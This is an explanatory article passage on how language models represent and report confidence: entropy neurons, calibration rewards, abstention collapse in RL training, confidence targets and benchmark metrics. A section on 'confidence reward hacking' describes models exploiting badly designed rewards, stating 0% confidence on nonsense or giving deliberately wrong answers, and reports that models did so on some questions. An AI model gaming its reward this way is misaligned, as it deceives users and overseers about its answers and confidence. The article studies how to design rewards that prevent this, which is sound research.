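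Entropy neurons work through layer normalisation, which rescales the signals just before the model computes its logits. Suppose the useful signal has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is then √(3² + 4²) = 5. After rescaling to a fixed length, the useful part is 3/5 of what it would otherwise have been, so every logit shrinks to 3/5 of its value. With two possible tokens, a gap of 5 between the logits becomes a gap of 3, and confidence falls from 99.3% to 95.3%. This has the same effect as raising the temperature, except that the model can set it separately for each token.

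The researchers tested this by fixing a neuron's activity at its average, once letting the normalisation scale adjust and once holding it constant. For randomly chosen neurons, the loss changed by about the same amount both times. For entropy neurons, it changed much less when the scale was held constant, so most of their effect passes through normalisation. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and several other models.

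One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active in repeated text, where the next token is usually easy to predict. Limiting its activity there reduced entropy by up to 70%.

They also found neurons that move the output towards or away from each token's overall frequency. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, predictions were closer to these frequencies when the model was less confident. This fits the earlier idea that an uncertain network falls back on its best constant guess.

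Entropy neurons explain only a little of a model's confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing the effect of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compared these neurons before and after post-training and found mostly the same ones with very similar weights. It concludes that they can't explain why post-training changes confidence, although it compared only the weights and didn't switch any neurons off. Since entropy neurons hardly change how a model ranks possible next tokens, they also can't explain why it prefers a false answer.

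### Rewarding an honest number

Training can reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues (2025), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence c. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

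The last term is smallest when c = p, so the model scores best by reporting the true probability. Its average score is then p², which grows with p, so it also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with p = 0.6, reporting 60% gives an average score of 0.36, while reporting 95% gives about 0.24.

The point for a right answer is essential. Without it, the best possible reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong. A model could then write nonsense, report 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The table gives the expected reward of a model that always reports its confidence honestly:

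| Chance of being right | Squared error only | Right answer, minus squared error | Right answer, minus twice the squared error | Right answer, minus cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Only the reward that subtracts the squared error once always increases with the chance of being right. If the penalty is doubled, a model gets a higher reward on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues prove that the squared-error reward is safe only if its weight is at most 1, and that cross-entropy is unsafe at any weight. They also report that models exploited unsafe rewards on some questions.

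For a right answer earning f(c) and a wrong one earning g(c), their general condition is that

f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0

for every c, and that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. In Damani and colleagues' reward, both ratios are −2 and both payoffs start at zero. A plain reward of 1 or 0 also meets the condition, but only weakly, because every stated confidence earns the same. It doesn't encourage false reports, and it doesn't discourage them.

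This approach is closely related to the test penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, and a model answers whenever its confidence c exceeds t. Averaging the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weight 2(1 − t), gives ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c² for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues' reward is therefore the model's weighted average score across all thresholds.

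Zhang and colleagues apply the squared error to token probabilities instead of a stated confidence number. They also reward "I don't know" more when the model's other attempts at the question were mostly wrong. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 30.8% across three sets of questions and two models.

### Collapse into silence

A simpler method is to make abstention one of the model's possible replies and penalise wrong answers. This would work for a perfectly rational model, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient-based training can teach a model to abstain on everything.

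If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, answering raises the expected score only above 82% confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time loses an average of 1.2 points per answer (0.6 − 0.4 × 4.5 = −1.2), and the quickest way to reduce this loss is to answer less often. If the same internal signal controls abstention on all questions, the model will also answer fewer of the questions it gets right 95% of the time, where answering earns an average of 0.725 points (0.95 − 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.725).

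Training should then recover by learning to answer those questions again. Let σ(v) be the probability that the model answers, where v is the number that training adjusts. The reward pushes v by

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × expected payoff from answering

Developers usually add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model. Its pull back towards the original value v₀ is

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × β(v₀ − v)

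where β sets its strength. Both contain the same factor, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only 0.001 when it answers one question in 1,000. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither force can do much to bring it back. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.2 towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

In an experiment with a model of 1.5 billion weights, this happened within ten training steps, on questions the model could still solve. A model with 7 billion weights eventually recovered, but that experiment was run only once. The proposed remedy is to train the model to always answer and state its confidence, as Damani and colleagues do, and to have it abstain only after training, when its stated confidence falls below a threshold.

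### Training a model to follow a target

The opposite failure is to answer every question. A model that gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else never gains by abstaining. Earlier attempts to teach one model several thresholds also failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why. In GRPO, a common training method, the model answers each question several times. Training subtracts the average reward for those answers from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation.

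The division removes the effect of the penalty's size. If six of eight answers are right and two are wrong, the adjusted rewards are 0.58 and −1.73 whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. The model therefore gets almost all its information about the target in its instructions from groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Che and colleagues found that when answers are rare, the division also makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1, so the model learns a threshold of 50% whatever the designer chose.

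He and colleagues keep the subtraction but drop the division. Penalties for high targets can then become so large that they dominate training, so the researchers multiply all rewards for a target p by a factor that gradually falls to 1 − p. This doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Averaged over eight benchmarks, their model with 4 billion weights abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

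The model therefore responds to the target, which Moon's untrained models hardly did. But its accuracy is only 81% when the user asks for 90%. Many of its training targets are low, which may be why it doesn't stop answering altogether. The average target was about 41%, so by the end of training, when the scaling is complete, a model with higher accuracy than that gains points even if it answers every question.

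### What confidence training teaches

A model with well-designed rewards might still learn a poor substitute for its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion weights. They used multiple-choice questions about science and other academic subjects, medicine, and arithmetic. For each question, they took two numbers from the probabilities of the options. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

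consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

where H is entropy and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. This probably understates what chat models can do, because the prompts left out the usual chat format and asked for confidence before the answer. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of each model, with an added output, to predict the original model's accuracy on each question. The training penalised prediction errors, and they repeated it five times for each model and dataset. On topics kept out of training, the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.73.

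For most subjects, the trained confidence followed consistency even more closely than accuracy, so the result may not be the success it appears to be. The table gives the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. "Last layer" and "middle layer" indicate where in the model the researchers read the confidence.

| Test questions | Accuracy, last layer | Consistency, last layer | Accuracy, middle layer | Consistency, middle layer |
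| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The model was highly confident on many medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a random guess, although its real accuracy was often close to zero. A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 75%, and many of these errors would pass it.

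Arithmetic was different because its test questions were much more like its training questions. The test set contained multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set contained harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions with one-digit numbers. The medical test questions covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin, none of which appeared in training.

To check that similarity was the reason, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every dataset. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic, but was closer to consistency on medicine and academic subjects. They then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

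Models learned to track consistency early in training. Later they learned how accurate they were on individual training questions, but on academic subjects and medicine this did not carry over to new topics.

The added output did not simply copy consistency from the logits, which a model computes right after its last layer, because confidence read from the middle layer still tracked consistency. With this change, however, the special ability to track accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared, and distance from the training data no longer made much difference. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

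Consistency is still useful because a model that has learned a subject well is usually right when its answers are consistent. This is why even the medical predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. But a model can learn a false statement as firmly as a true one, and Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may not be detectable using the model alone. An ensemble has the same weakness when all its networks make the same mistake.

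The experiment covered only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without writing out any reasoning. A model that reasons first may find a contradiction and lower its confidence, and larger models may behave differently. The trained copies could also no longer answer questions, whereas Damani and colleagues train one model to answer and state its confidence. Confidence rewards may still work under these other conditions, but a good calibration score on familiar questions doesn't show that a model can detect its confident errors on new ones.

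### What benchmarks measure

One benchmark that He and colleagues used is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0, so to maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. It is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong.

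Suppose two models each get 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers as a share of answers given | Hallucination rate | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9% | 90% | 81 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% | 38% | −10 |

Model A has the higher hallucination rate even though its answers are far more reliable. The rate measures how often a model answers when it should have declined. It therefore reflects confidence only through the model's decision to answer, and it doesn't measure whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

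A test can also measure reliability, meaning whether a model gives the right answer every time, without measuring confidence. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 easy questions right on the first try, but only 85 right on all five tries. Then it answered at least ten questions correctly on one try and incorrectly on another. Asking again could expose those errors, but neither score depends on the model's confidence.
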